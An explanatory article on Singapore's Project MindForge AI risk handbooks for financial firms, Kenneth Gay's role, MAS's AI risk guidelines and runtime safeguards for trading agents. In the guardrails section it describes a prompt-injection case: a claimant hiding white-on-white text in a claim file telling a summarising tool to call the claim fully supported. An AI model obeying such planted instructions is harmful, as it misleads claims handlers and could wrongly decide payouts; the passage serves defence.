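# Kenneth Gay and Project MindForge: AI risk handbooks for Singapore's financial sector

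## How a project for banks came to cover insurers and asset managers

Project MindForge is a consortium of financial firms, industry associations and technology companies that writes guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence in finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and its regulator of banks, insurers and capital markets, launched it in mid-2023 and leads it. In the first phase, six banks and their partners drew up a risk framework for generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content. In the second phase, insurers and asset managers joined, and the project expanded to cover all kinds of AI. The consortium finished this phase in March 2026 with a toolkit of three handbooks.

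Much of MindForge's design predates Kenneth Gay's time as MAS's Chief FinTech Officer, though Gay held that post when the toolkit came out and spoke for MAS in the announcement. According to the MAS release quoted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS Setup Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN)* (2024), Gay became Chief FinTech Officer (Designate) on 6 November 2024 and took over on 1 February 2025 from Sopnendu Mohanty, who had led MAS's FinTech and Innovation Group since 2015. Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, named four areas for Gay to drive: payments innovation, asset tokenisation, AI and quantum applications. The group handles both regulatory policy and development strategy for technology in finance, according to the Singapore Government Directory's *Fintech and Innovation Group* entry.

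By then, Gay had spent more than 20 years at MAS. Two earlier jobs listed in the biography on the Global Inclusive Growth Summit's *Kenneth Gay* page are relevant to MindForge. Gay headed the Prudential Policy Department, which develops capital and liquidity standards, including Singapore's version of the international bank rules known as Basel III. Gay later ran the Enterprise Knowledge Department, which sets MAS's own data policies and builds software for its supervisors and central bankers, and worked there on generative AI for internal use.

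### The principles MindForge started from

MAS had been working on AI in finance for five years before MindForge. In 2018 it issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). The MindForge Consortium's *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks*, the white paper from phase one, reprints all of them. Under the principles, a firm must be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs to a decision. It must hold decisions made with AI to at least the ethical standards it applies to human decisions, and it is accountable for the models it buys as well as the ones it builds. Customers who ask should get a clear explanation of what data was used in a decision and how the data affected it.

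MAS wrote these principles for technology that "assists or replaces human decision-making". That description fits traditional AI well, meaning machine learning systems that predict, score or classify, such as a model that flags a card payment as likely fraud.

These principles are general, so each firm has to work out what to check and when. MAS and a group of firms began the Veritas Initiative in 2019 to supply that detail, according to the MindForge Consortium's executive summary. The law firm Linklaters dates the resulting methodology and toolkit to 2020 to 2023. The Veritas method has 51 checklist questions covering each stage of an AI system's life, from defining its purpose, through preparing the data and building the model, to deploying and monitoring it.

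Veritas extended beyond banks. Caproasia lists seven firms that tried fitting the method into their internal governance, including the insurer Singapore Life. Phase one of MindForge covered only banking, so it was narrower than the work it built on, and adding insurers later partly restored the earlier scope.

### Phase one and its forty risks

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made generative AI available to every bank's staff and customers. Heng Swee Keat, then Deputy Prime Minister, announced MindForge at the Point Zero Forum on 26 June 2023, and MAS declared phase one complete on 15 November. The MAS release, carried by Mondo Visione as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop Generative AI Risk Framework* (2023), lists the members: the banks DBS, OCBC, UOB, Standard Chartered, Citi and HSBC, the Association of Banks in Singapore, Google Cloud, Microsoft, the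 consultancy Accenture, and MAS itself. MAS had only the executive summary ready that day and promised the full white paper for January 2024. Linklaters dates its publication to May.

Much of the white paper tests the FEAT principles against generative AI. The consortium concluded that the 14 principles still covered the outcomes that matter, but wanted one change. The first fairness principle protects people from unjustified disadvantage in AI-driven decisions. The consortium wanted it to cover the whole life of a system, because bias can enter through the training data, long before any decision is made. It also thought MAS should widen its definition of the technology, since a system that drafts a marketing email may not assist any decision.

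The harder problem in practice was that a bank must answer to its customers and its regulator for the output of a large language model it licenses from a vendor, even though it often cannot see what the model was trained on and may be unable to change it. By contrast, a bank that builds a credit model usually owns the data behind it and can inspect both. The consortium returned to the problem of licensed models under nearly every FEAT heading.

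The best-known product of phase one is the list of risks at the back of the white paper, 40 of them in seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 2 | Data that under-represents some groups |
| Ethics and impact | 4 | Toxic output; carbon emissions from running large models |
| Accountability and governance | 5 | Little control over a vendor's model; too little human oversight |
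| Transparency and explainability | 4 | Training data of unknown origin; users who mistake the system for a person |
| Legal and regulatory | 8 | Copyright infringement; data processed in the wrong jurisdiction |
| Monitoring and stability | 10 | Hallucination (fluent output with no basis in any source); outdated training data |
| Cyber and data security | 7 | Prompt injection (input written to defeat a system's safeguards); data leakage |

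The last three rows hold 25 of the 40 risks. The consortium recommended new principles beyond FEAT in these same areas, so the count gives some idea of how far a framework from 2018 fell short of covering generative AI. It is only a rough guide, because the categories overlap (the consortium files hallucination under stability but notes that it also affects fairness, ethics and legal exposure), and a shorter table earlier in the same paper has 39 entries because it leaves out prompt injection.

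To test the framework, UOB, Standard Chartered, HSBC, Citi, Accenture and Microsoft built an experimental assistant called Compliance Co-Pilot, which answers questions about anti-money-laundering and credit risk rules from several countries. The software splits policy documents into passages and stores them in a searchable database. When a compliance officer asks a question, it retrieves the closest passages and passes them to one of OpenAI's GPT models, which writes an answer with citations. The team rated each risk by the severity and probability of harm, before and after safeguards. The risk of hallucination fell from high to moderate because an answer drawn from retrieved text is less likely to be invented. The risks from the outside vendor's lack of accountability and the unknown origin of the training data stayed high, and a bank cannot remove either on its own.

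Compliance specialists from several banks also tested the assistant on nearly 200 questions. The white paper reports 76% accuracy, but that figure includes answers marked "accurate but incomplete". An incomplete answer about what the law requires can be as bad for a bank as a wrong one, so the test supports the consortium's insistence on expert supervision more than it supports the tool.

The white paper also contains a reference architecture, a diagram of the parts a firm needs to run generative AI at scale. Computing power, a foundation model and the firm's own data form the base. The layers above deploy the model and connect it to the applications staff use. Guardrails, human review and monitoring apply to every layer. The design does not depend on any one vendor's products, which matters because the consortium includes Google and Microsoft. The consortium cautioned that the architecture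 was a sample, not a norm to comply with, Fintech News Singapore reported.

The phase one white paper suggests some broad guardrails, such as due diligence on vendors and human checks on output, but the consortium left detailed mitigations for the individual risks to the next phase.

### Two expansions

*MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) reports that phase two expanded the project to insurance and asset management, and beyond generative AI. These expansions came at different times. MAS announced the move into new sectors in the November 2023 release that closed phase one, aiming to extend the generative AI framework to the whole financial industry. It also planned experiments in money laundering controls, sustainability and cyber security. The release did not extend the framework to other kinds of AI.

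The plan had changed a year later, when the Investment Management Association of Singapore (IMAS) held a workshop for its members on 18 October 2024. The notice, IMAS's *Project MindForge Phase 2 Virtual Workshop* (2024), describes an "AI Governance Handbook" for organisations at every level of experience with AI, which the consortium would write with industry over the next 15 months. The notice used "generative" only to describe phase one. By November 2025, when the first of the three handbooks came out, the consortium was addressing traditional, generative and agentic AI together. Agentic AI plans and takes actions through software tools, with some independence from people. RegTech Analyst's *MAS releases AI risk management toolkit for finance* contrasts it with systems that only generate outputs.

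The old scope would have missed some uses of AI in insurance. Suppose an insurer prices health cover with a model that predicts each applicant's future claims. This is traditional AI, with no prompt to inject and no text to hallucinate, so much of the forty-risk list does not apply. Biased data is still a risk, but it raises a different question than it does in a chatbot. Insurers ordinarily charge people according to their risk, so someone has to decide which price differences are fair and whether a harmless-looking input, such as a postcode, is a proxy for something the insurer has no good reason to use. FEAT and Veritas would help with those decisions, but a bank's framework for generative AI would help little. An insurer that used both traditional and generative AI would have had to reconcile two sets of guidance itself.

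Another hypothetical example, from asset management, is an agent that watches a fund's holdings and places trades to keep them within the client's limits. Phase one relied heavily on people reviewing what a model produced, which works for Compliance Co-Pilot because an officer reads the answer before acting on it. The trading agent's output is the trade itself, so by the time anyone reviews it, the fund may own the wrong bonds. The useful controls apply before the trade: which accounts the agent can reach, how large an order it may place alone, and who can stop it.

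Banks also have pricing models and could deploy trading agents, so the change in technology probably mattered more than the change in sector. Insurers and asset managers have different duties to customers than banks do, and their inclusion brought in people who knew those duties first-hand.

### Who took part

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge*, a law firm's guide, lists the phase two members by name. The 12 banks are the original six plus GXS, Julius Baer, Maybank, MUFG Bank, SMBC and UBS. The eight insurers are AIA, Great Eastern Life, HSBC Life, Income Insurance, Manulife, MSIG, Munich Re and Prudential, and the four capital market firms are BlackRock, Eastspring Investments, GIC and State Street. The total of 24 financial firms matches the number MAS gave when it released the toolkit. Five industry associations also took part, representing banks, general insurers, life insurers,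 investment managers and fintech companies. Banks still made up half of the financial firms, and asset management had the fewest firms taking part directly. Most of the 24 are large, so smaller firms would have had to rely mainly on their associations.

The list of technology and consulting partners is less certain. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia names four: Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Fintech News Singapore includes the chipmaker NVIDIA among the collaborators. The official list is in Annex A to MAS's March 2026 release, but the copy of the release in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) mentions the annex without reproducing it. NVIDIA probably belongs on the list, because the law firm names 33 members in total and Human Resources Online's *MAS unveils AI Risk Management Toolkit for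 Singapore's financial services sector* (2026) counts 34 besides MAS. The law firm compiled its list while two of the handbooks were still unpublished, so NVIDIA may have joined later.

### What belongs to Gay

The same law firm's guide mistakenly dates MAS's announcement of the end of phase one to 13 November 2025, which would be nine months into Gay's tenure. MAS's release is dated 15 November 2023, and Rajah & Tann Asia (2023) gave the same date at the time. The guide may have the wrong year because the first handbook of phase two appeared in November 2025.

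Phase one was finished more than a year before Gay took over, and Mohanty announced the expansion to insurers and asset managers. Phase two was under way by the October 2024 workshop, before Gay was named to the post. GFTN's *MindForge* lists Alan Lim, who headed MAS's Financial Infrastructure and Artificial Intelligence Office, as the speaker for the session that launched phase two. The page is undated, but the governance handbook it describes matches the plan in the workshop notice.

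Gay's role was to bring the work to completion. If drafting began with the workshop, Gay led the group for about 13 of the 17 months it took, and all three handbooks came out in that time. Gay may also have helped bring agentic AI into the project. The 2023 release and the 2024 workshop notice don't mention it, but it was added to the project's stated scope before the first handbook appeared. That timing fits Gay's tenure, but it also fits the technology's development in 2025, and MAS has credited the toolkit to the consortium as a whole.

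## What the three handbooks ask a financial institution to do

The consortium wrote the three handbooks for different readers. The *Executive Handbook*, published in November 2025, gives senior managers 26 pages on 17 "considerations", each a broad aim, such as keeping a record of the firm's AI, with practices for meeting it. The *Operationalisation Handbook*, published in March 2026, explains in 173 pages how to carry out those practices. It includes illustrations from member firms, appendices and supporting materials, according to Linklaters, so its natural readers are the risk, technology and procurement staff who do the work. The *Implementation Examples*, also from March 2026, are 23 pages of case studies. Updates to the *Operationalisation Handbook* will follow as the industry's use of AI matures, according to *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026),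 a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

The *Operationalisation Handbook* has four parts, and the 17 considerations fit into them roughly as follows.

| Part | Considerations |
|---|---|
| Scope and oversight | 1. Assign responsibility for AI, up to senior management and the board |
| AI risk management | 2. Write policies, procedures and standards<br>3. Add AI risks to the firm's overall risk framework and risk appetite<br>4. Improve procurement, vendor assessment and contracts for third-party AI<br>5. Assess the risk of each use case and apply proportionate controls<br>6. Keep an AI inventory |
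| AI lifecycle management | 7. Check the purpose and design of the use case<br>8. Check that the intended use of data is acceptable<br>9. Manage the risks and limitations of the data<br>10. Assess the AI risks that a vendor's product adds<br>11. Build in guardrails and choose metrics<br>12. Test and review before deployment<br>13. Plan the deployment, the monitoring and the contingencies<br>14. Monitor the use case<br>15. Record and review changes |
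| Enablers | 16. Give staff the skills, knowledge and culture to manage AI risk<br>17. Support deployment so that AI is fit for purpose |

Linklaters lists the considerations in this order but doesn't divide them, so the grouping is an inference from the law firms' descriptions of each part. Consideration 2 could also belong under oversight. Consideration 17 is vaguely worded, but it probably concerns the shared systems on which a firm runs its AI, since the enablers part covers infrastructure.

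Nine of the 17 apply to a single use case, meaning one particular application of AI in a firm. The same model can have several use cases with very different risks. A language model that tidies up meeting notes needs few controls, but using it to draft letters refusing insurance claims is a separate use case that needs stricter ones. The consortium wants controls to be proportionate to the risk, the nature of the business and the scale of its AI use, so a small firm should not have to apply all 173 pages to every tool.

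### One tool, step by step

A hypothetical health insurer handles 40,000 claims a year. It licenses a generative AI tool that reads the forms, bills, emails and medical reports in each claim file and writes a half-page summary. A claims handler then decides whether to pay. The steps in the next table come from the considerations, while the inputs, job titles and records are one plausible way an insurer could fill them in.

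| Step | What goes in | Who decides | What record comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Answers from departments and vendors about where they use AI | AI risk team | A confirmed use case with a named owner |
| Inventory entry | Purpose, vendor, model version, data | Owner, with a check by the risk team | An entry in the AI inventory |
| Materiality assessment | Possible harm, number of claimants, reliance on the summary | Owner proposes a rating; risk team challenges it | A rating with reasons |
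| Purpose and data checks | Design of the tool, types of personal data | Legal and data protection staff | A permitted purpose and permitted data |
| Vendor review | Vendor's disclosures, draft contract | Procurement and risk teams; a senior manager accepts any gaps | A vendor file that lists the gaps |
| Guardrails and metrics | Likely failures, tolerable error rates | Claims and technology teams | A specification with thresholds |
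| Testing | Past claim files and experts' summaries of them | A reviewer from outside the project | A test report |
| Deployment | Test report, monitoring plan, contingency plan | Head of claims, or a committee if the rating is high | An approval with conditions |
| Monitoring | Samples of summaries, complaints, handlers' corrections | Owner | A log of errors and responses |
| Change control | Notices of changes by the vendor or staff | Owner for small changes; the original reviewers for large ones | A version history and new test results |

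Identification is easy here because the insurer is buying something new, which prompts a review. The insurer could more easily miss the same function if the vendor of its existing claims software added a "summarise" button in a routine update. Staff might then use it for months before anyone entered it in the AI inventory, the firm's central record of its AI use cases. Inventory entries can also become outdated, for instance when a vendor replaces the model version an entry names.

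The risk materiality assessment, a judgment of how much risk a use case carries, determines how strict later controls must be. The insurer could use the rating method that the Compliance Co-Pilot team used in phase one. The insurer's most likely mistake is to rate the tool as low risk because a person makes the decision. A handler with a heavy caseload may read only the summary. If the summary leaves out a doctor's remark that the symptoms began after the policy started, the handler may wrongly refuse the claim for a pre-existing condition. The rating should therefore reflect how handlers will actually work.

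The purpose check limits what the tool may do. Summarising a file for a handler and ranking claimants by suspicion of fraud are separate purposes, even if the vendor sells both functions in one package. The data checks cover what the insurer feeds into the tool and what happens to that data afterwards. Claimants hand over medical reports to get their bills paid, so the insurer should find out whether the vendor keeps the files to train its own models. The checks also cover data quality, because a faint scan or a missing page can lead to a fluent summary of an incomplete file.

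### When the vendor withholds information

Third-party AI is AI that a firm buys or receives from a vendor, including features the vendor adds to software the firm already uses. Consideration 4 covers the firm's general practices for third-party AI, such as its standard contracts, and consideration 10 covers one product in one use case. The insurer may already have approved a vendor for marketing emails, but that approval is little evidence of how well the vendor's model reads medical reports.

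The *Operationalisation Handbook*, as quoted by Fintech News Singapore, holds financial institutions accountable for AI they buy from vendors, as the FEAT principles do. MAS's October 2026 Guidelines take the same position, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The insurer is therefore accountable for a system that its vendor can change.

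A vendor's update can bring in unreviewed AI in two ways. It can add AI to a product that had none, so the firm may have no inventory entry, rating or test for it. Or it can change an AI product the firm has already approved, for example by retraining the model or altering its guardrails, so the firm's paperwork describes an earlier version. Fintech News Singapore reports that many contracts do not require vendors to tell the firm when they add or modify an AI component.

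The consortium's advice is to begin by working out which current vendors supply AI, including AI embedded in other products. It suggests asking them directly, particularly when a contract comes up for renewal. For the details, an appendix to the handbook contains the AI Card, a disclosure form for vendors to complete. It covers:

- a description of the model
- its intended use
- its technical limitations
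- the means of monitoring it
- information about its training data

Firms can adapt the form. The claims insurer might add questions about handwriting, which languages the tool handles reliably, and how long the vendor keeps files. A completed card is only the vendor's account of its product, so the insurer needs to check it against what the tool does.

Vendors tend to decline requests about training data, often saying it is commercially sensitive, and most firms have no documented process for deciding whether to press them. The consortium discusses indemnities, compensatory testing and outside attestation as partial remedies for incomplete disclosure.

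An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover certain losses. A vendor that refuses to describe its training data may offer one against claims that the model infringes intellectual property. This gives the vendor a reason to be careful and the insurer a way to recover money. But it takes effect only after something has gone wrong, and it cannot repair the insurer's reputation or its relationships with customers. For the claims tool, an indemnity limited to intellectual property would also not cover the main danger, which is that the insurer refuses a valid claim. The insurer would bear that loss itself.

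In compensatory testing, the firm runs the product through a range of scenarios before buying it and measures how it performs on the risks that matter. This can reveal much that the vendor has left out. For example, the insurer could discover that the tool makes more mistakes with reports written in Chinese than in English, even without access to the training data. But tests cannot show whether the vendor had the right to use that data, and their results apply only to the version tested.

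In outside attestation, an auditor or another trusted body inspects what the vendor will not show its customers. The auditor can confirm that the vendor meets a regulatory requirement or has properly implemented a recognised standard. The insurer still cannot inspect the system directly, and an auditor who examines the vendor's security and development controls may not check whether the tool correctly summarises a Singapore hospital's discharge notes. The insurer would have to test that itself.

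The remedies cover different gaps, so the insurer may need all of them, and some gaps would still remain. Someone has to decide whether to accept those gaps or decline to use the vendor, and the vendor file should record who decided and why.

Fintech News Singapore adds advice that it does not attribute to the handbook. It recommends that the risk team own, and the legal team approve, a one-page framework for handling incomplete disclosures. It also recommends amending existing contracts so that vendors must give notice of new AI features, significant retraining and changes in how they handle data. Both ideas fit the consortium's approach, and the notice clause directly addresses the update problem. The outlet gives no evidence for its claim that most vendors will accept such a clause on request, and a small insurer that buys a large technology company's standard service may have little power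 to insist on one.

The consortium advises firms to extend their existing procurement, legal and cyber security reviews and to fix where those reviews fall short for AI, so none of this work requires a new department.

### From guardrails to change control

The insurer could also draw on a separate publication for guardrails, the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking*, published four days after MAS released the toolkit. The association based it on more than 30 use cases at its members, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. One of the handbook's two worked examples is document extraction and summarisation. A companion spreadsheet shows which stage of a system's life each guardrail belongs to.

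The insurer might require the tool to cite the page behind every statement and forbid it from recommending a decision. The insurer also has to consider that outsiders with money at stake write much of what the tool reads. A claimant could hide an instruction in a document, in white text on a white page, to describe the claim as fully supported. This is prompt injection, one of the forty risks from phase one. The tool should treat everything in a claim file as material to summarise and never as an instruction.

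The metrics should count invented facts and omitted facts separately. Page citations help a handler catch invented facts, but nothing in a summary shows which facts were omitted. If the insurer counted incomplete summaries as accurate, as the Compliance Co-Pilot test did with incomplete answers, it would hide the most harmful errors.

Testing has statistical limits too. Suppose the reviewer compares the tool's summaries of 200 past claims with experts' summaries and finds no serious omissions. A common rule of thumb for tests with no failures puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at three divided by the number of trials. Here that is 3/200, or 1.5%, so this result is still compatible with serious omissions in up to 600 of the year's 40,000 claims. For a use case with a high materiality rating, the insurer might reasonably require a larger test, with extra files from the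 languages and illnesses where errors seem most likely.

The consortium wants firms to prepare their monitoring and contingency plans before deployment, and to deploy in a way that suits the risk. The insurer might begin with one team whose handlers still read every file in full, then extend the tool to simple claims. As a fallback, handlers would go back to working without summaries. That plan fails if the insurer has cut its claims staff on the assumption that the tool will always be available. Handlers also need training, which falls under the enablers, so that they know which kinds of omission to look for.

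Once the tool is in use, the insurer has to keep checking it. Suppose staff check 100 summaries a month and usually find one serious omission. The vendor then retrains the model without telling anyone, and the true rate rises from 1% to 3%. Staff will now find about three a month, but at the old rate they would find three or more in about 8% of months by chance, so one such month is weak evidence of a change. While the insurer waits for more evidence, the new version adds about 67 serious omissions a month across all claims. If the vendor had given notice, the insurer could have run the original 200 test files on the new version and compared the results file by file before handlers relied on it. Sampling is therefore a poor substitute for notice of changes, but it is still necessary because vendors may not give notice and because the claims change too.

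Change control also covers the insurer's own decisions. A manager might propose paying claims under S$500 automatically whenever the summary shows no problem. The software would be the same, but no handler could catch an error before a claim was paid or refused. The consortium advises firms to revisit or supplement the original evaluation when they use an AI product beyond its original scope. In this case, the insurer should return to the materiality assessment and repeat the steps that depend on it.

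### The case studies

The four case studies come from the banks DBS and Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an investment firm the consortium does not name. Yeo describes only the DBS case in any detail.

DBS reviews proposed uses of AI under its Responsible Data Use framework, which covers legal and security requirements, ethical considerations and governance controls over deployment. It also assesses each use case for materiality, and accountability extends to senior management and the board. The bank keeps all its AI models in a central repository so that staff can track each one from development through use. These arrangements closely resemble considerations 1, 5 and 6. However, the consortium's inventory tracks use cases rather than models, so a bank that uses one model for several purposes needs a way to link that model to each use case.

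DBS illustrates the approach with CodeBuddy, a generative AI assistant it built in-house to make its programmers more productive. Its safeguards include human oversight, strict data controls and phased deployment. A programmer who reviews suggested code can reject faulty or insecure passages before they reach a live banking system. Data controls matter because a bank's code can contain passwords and details of its defences. Phased deployment limits the damage from problems that the tests missed.

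CodeBuddy is an easier case than the claims tool. Programmers can test code automatically, while the only sure way to check a summary for omissions is to read the whole file. A bank that builds its own assistant also has more control over when the assistant changes, although it would still depend on a vendor if it licensed the underlying model.

Yeo's account of the DBS case describes practice but gives no measured results, such as time saved, defects in the code or errors that reviewers caught, even though DBS built CodeBuddy to raise productivity. Rahmat Lim & Partners likewise describes the case studies as a record of "experiences and lessons learned". According to QA Financial, Sameer Gupta, DBS's chief analytics officer, said the handbook and examples would help firms put responsible AI principles into practice, but DBS helped write both. Another bank could use the case as a model for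 its own committees and records, but it would need figures from DBS or a trial of its own to judge whether CodeBuddy's human reviewers catch enough bad code to justify their time.

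## How the handbooks fit with the regulator's guidelines

On 13 November 2025, MAS published a draft of its Guidelines on AI Risk Management, which sets out what it expects of firms. The consortium's handbook shows ways to meet those expectations. Chia Der Jiun, MAS's managing director, explained this relationship the same day in the speech *Creating the future of finance* (2025). In *MAS consults on guidelines for AI risk management*, Felicia Tan quotes his example: the Guidelines will require risk materiality assessments, and the handbook will provide examples of how firms do them.

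The draft guidelines left many details for the consortium to work out. MAS wanted each assessment to consider a use case's impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. With the health insurer's claims tool, a bad summary may lose a claimant a valid payout, the insurer cannot inspect the model, and busy claims handlers may read only the summary. The insurer still has to decide how to score those facts and what score requires stricter tests. Two careful insurers could make different choices, and MAS could accept both.

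The arrangement also lets the two documents change at different speeds. The Guidelines will take almost three years to go from first draft to full effect, but the consortium can revise its examples as the technology changes. The Singapore FinTech Association's *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a notice for a session on the handbook, makes the same distinction between MAS's supervisory expectations and an industry "how-to" guide.

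### From a review of banks to guidelines for every firm

The Guidelines grew out of MAS's 2024 review of how key banks use AI, published that December. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, lists some of the practices MAS commended. These include setting up forums across departments to prevent gaps in managing AI risk, and updating control standards as banks use more AI, including the standards for testing performance in new use cases. MAS also commended writing clear rules on fair, ethical, accountable and transparent use, the four themes of the 2018 FEAT principles.

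MAS drew on this review and on discussions with financial institutions to write the draft, according to its November 2025 release, carried by Mondo Visione. It proposed to apply the Guidelines to every financial institution. Work on the Guidelines, much like MindForge, started with banks and widened to the whole sector, so insurers and fund managers had reason to check whether expectations based largely on bank practice suited them.

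The consultation, open until 31 January 2026, gave them a chance to object. Firms outside the consortium could also comment. The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents asset managers, and ASIFMA (2026), the Asian securities industry's association, both sent responses the day before it closed. ASIFMA strongly supported MAS's aim of promoting responsible AI adoption while protecting consumers and markets. It addressed its letter to Alan Lim, whom GFTN had listed as the speaker at the launch of MindForge's second phase, so at least one senior official was involved in both the guidelines and MindForge.

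MAS issued the final Guidelines on 7 October 2026. It reported "strong support" among respondents for a principles-based and risk-proportionate approach, according to Benicia Tan's *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026). That is weak evidence that respondents supported the details, since firms would welcome an approach that leaves them discretion.

The clearest change from the draft is the timetable. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). The final version keeps that deadline for half of the expectations and allows two years for the rest. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* had predicted that the draft would require major compliance work, and MAS may have extended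 the timetable in response to similar concerns among respondents.

### What MAS expects, and by when

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises MAS's four key expectations. Financial institutions should:

- strengthen oversight of AI risks, with clear accountability
- identify, assess and manage those risks throughout the AI life cycle
- manage the risks of third-party AI
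- apply the Guidelines in proportion to their risk

The board and senior management are responsible for the oversight, which includes setting the firm's risk appetite and policies.

Benicia Tan lists the deadlines by section number, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the subjects due on each date. The next table combines both with the handbook's considerations. The match between each section and its subject is inferred from the order of subjects in the draft.

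| Section of the Guidelines | Subject | Deadline | Closest handbook considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Oversight | 7 October 2027 | 1 |
| 4 | Risk management systems, policies and procedures | 7 October 2027 | 2–6 |
| 5 | Life cycle controls | 7 October 2028 | 7–15 |
| 6 | Capability and capacity | 7 October 2028 | 16–17 |

The four subjects closely match the handbook's four parts, so a firm can work through the handbook in order. By October 2027 the claims insurer should have an inventory entry and a materiality rating for its tool. It then has another year to bring its testing, monitoring and change control up to MAS's expectations. Rating the tool first makes sense because the controls depend on the rating, but it means an insurer could rate the tool as high risk in 2027 and keep using it for months with controls that fall short. A cautious board would set an earlier deadline for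 the highest-rated tools.

Third-party AI is harder to place in the table because the consortium splits vendor work between two parts of the handbook. In the draft, MAS listed third-party risk among the controls, alongside data management, fairness, human oversight and testing. If MAS kept that arrangement, much of the vendor work would fall under the 2028 deadline. Renegotiating contracts takes time, so a firm that waited until 2028 to ask vendors for notice of changes would probably miss the deadline.

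CNA reports that the accountability rule in the final Guidelines covers AI that third parties operate, as well as AI they develop or provide. Suppose an insurer pays a contractor to run its telephone hotline, and the contractor uses AI to decide which callers speak to a person first. The insurer would be accountable if the system kept urgent callers waiting, even if it had never seen the software. It therefore needs to ask service contractors, as well as software vendors, about their AI.

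Proportionality gives small firms some relief. A fund manager with ten staff and one licensed AI writing assistant does not need a bank's committees, but it must still judge how much oversight is enough, and it has fewer specialists to do so.

### What a firm risks by departing from either document

Chia's word "require" overstates the Guidelines' legal force. MAS can impose binding requirements through notices and directions, but it says that a firm that departs from guidelines commits no criminal offence and faces no civil penalty. How well the firm observes them may, however, affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk.

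In practice this gives firms a strong reason to comply. Linklaters judged the draft less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, but told clients that it contained detailed controls they "must adopt". An insurer with no AI inventory in late 2027 would not be prosecuted for that alone, but MAS could treat the gap as a sign of weak risk management and supervise the insurer more closely. Binding laws, such as those on personal data, apply to the insurer's AI regardless.

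The handbooks have no legal force. An insurer can question vendors with its own form instead of the consortium's AI Card, as long as it gets the information it needs. Any risk in departing from the handbooks is indirect. MAS led the consortium, so its supervisors may know the handbook's methods well and ask a firm why it chose weaker ones. MAS also does not have to be satisfied with a firm that follows the handbook, because the firm could copy one of the handbook's rating methods exactly and still rate a dangerous tool as low risk.

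### A toolkit written for a draft

The consortium finished the toolkit before MAS finalised the Guidelines. The *Executive Handbook* was intended to support implementation of the proposed version, according to Linklaters. The consortium published the other two handbooks on 20 March 2026, seven weeks after the consultation closed and more than six months before the final text. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, MAS was still reviewing the consultation responses at the time.

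The handbooks are companion guides that the consortium will update in line with MAS's guidelines, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. No revised edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, two months after MAS issued the final guidelines, so firms are still working from handbooks written for the draft version.

The mismatch is probably modest. The four subjects in the draft reappear in the final timetable, and an inventory or materiality rating prepared under the handbook should still be useful. The details are a greater risk. A firm that planned around the draft's 12-month transition has more time for half the work, and one that defined third-party AI narrowly may have left out its service contractors. The Singapore FinTech Association encouraged firms of all sizes to prepare for the Guidelines by applying the handbook. That was good advice in March for the basic records, but firms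 should now check their work against the final text.

### Further guidance for AI agents

The Guidelines apply to all forms of AI, including agents, but Benicia Tan reports that MAS plans to consult the sector in 2027 on what additional guidance for agentic AI would be useful. A firm using an agent to trade for a fund, for example, needs a way to stop a bad order before it reaches the market.

Industry work on that problem had already begun. In a March 2026 release, MAS promised a workgroup to follow MindForge under BuildFin.ai, its programme for firms, technology providers and researchers to work on shared problems (FF News, *MAS Partners Industry to Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). On 3 July, MAS and a group of financial institutions and fintech companies published a white paper developed under the same programme, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) (Chloe Lim,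 *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, 2026). MAS invited other firms to join the BuildFin.ai workgroup and help shape later versions.

SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Suppose the fund's trading agent decides to sell S$2 million of bonds. It must first declare the sale. The checkpoint then confirms that the firm has authorised the agent to make such a sale and assesses the sale against the firm's policies and risk limits. The order goes to the market only if the sale passes. The firm keeps a record so staff can later work out what happened and correct any harm.

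The checkpoint depends on the limits the firm sets. If the firm allows orders of up to S$5 million and sets no daily total, the agent could sell S$20 million of bonds in ten orders, each of which would pass. Someone has to foresee that pattern and write a limit for it, which takes the same kind of judgement as the handbook's materiality assessment.

The white paper includes case studies from corporate banking, wealth management and insurance. Of the four participants Lim names (Ant Financial, OCBC, Visa and Mastercard), only OCBC was a member of MindForge's second phase. The arrival of payment companies is unsurprising, since payments are among the first tasks a customer might give an agent. Lim says firms have already applied the framework to client engagement, payments and treasury operations, but this doesn't show that it prevents losses.

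Baker McKenzie says SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate what future guidance will contain. A firm that builds its controls around SAFR may therefore have to change them after the 2027 consultation. SAFR's status is easy to misread because Baker McKenzie also calls it an "Information Paper" from MAS, the label MAS gave its December 2024 review, which later became a basis for the Guidelines. Lim calls SAFR an industry white paper.

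MAS has also assigned this work to its Future of Finance Institute, which had started operations by early November 2026. Tan Nai Lun (2026) reports in *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus* that the institute will develop good practices for agentic AI and help firms strengthen their AI risk management. Its interim chief executive is Alan Lim. Later that month, Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's Deputy Prime Minister and MAS's chairman, made safe agentic transactions one of three national AI missions for finance, along with preventing financial crime and financing small businesses, according to the summary of his ministerial keynote (2026).

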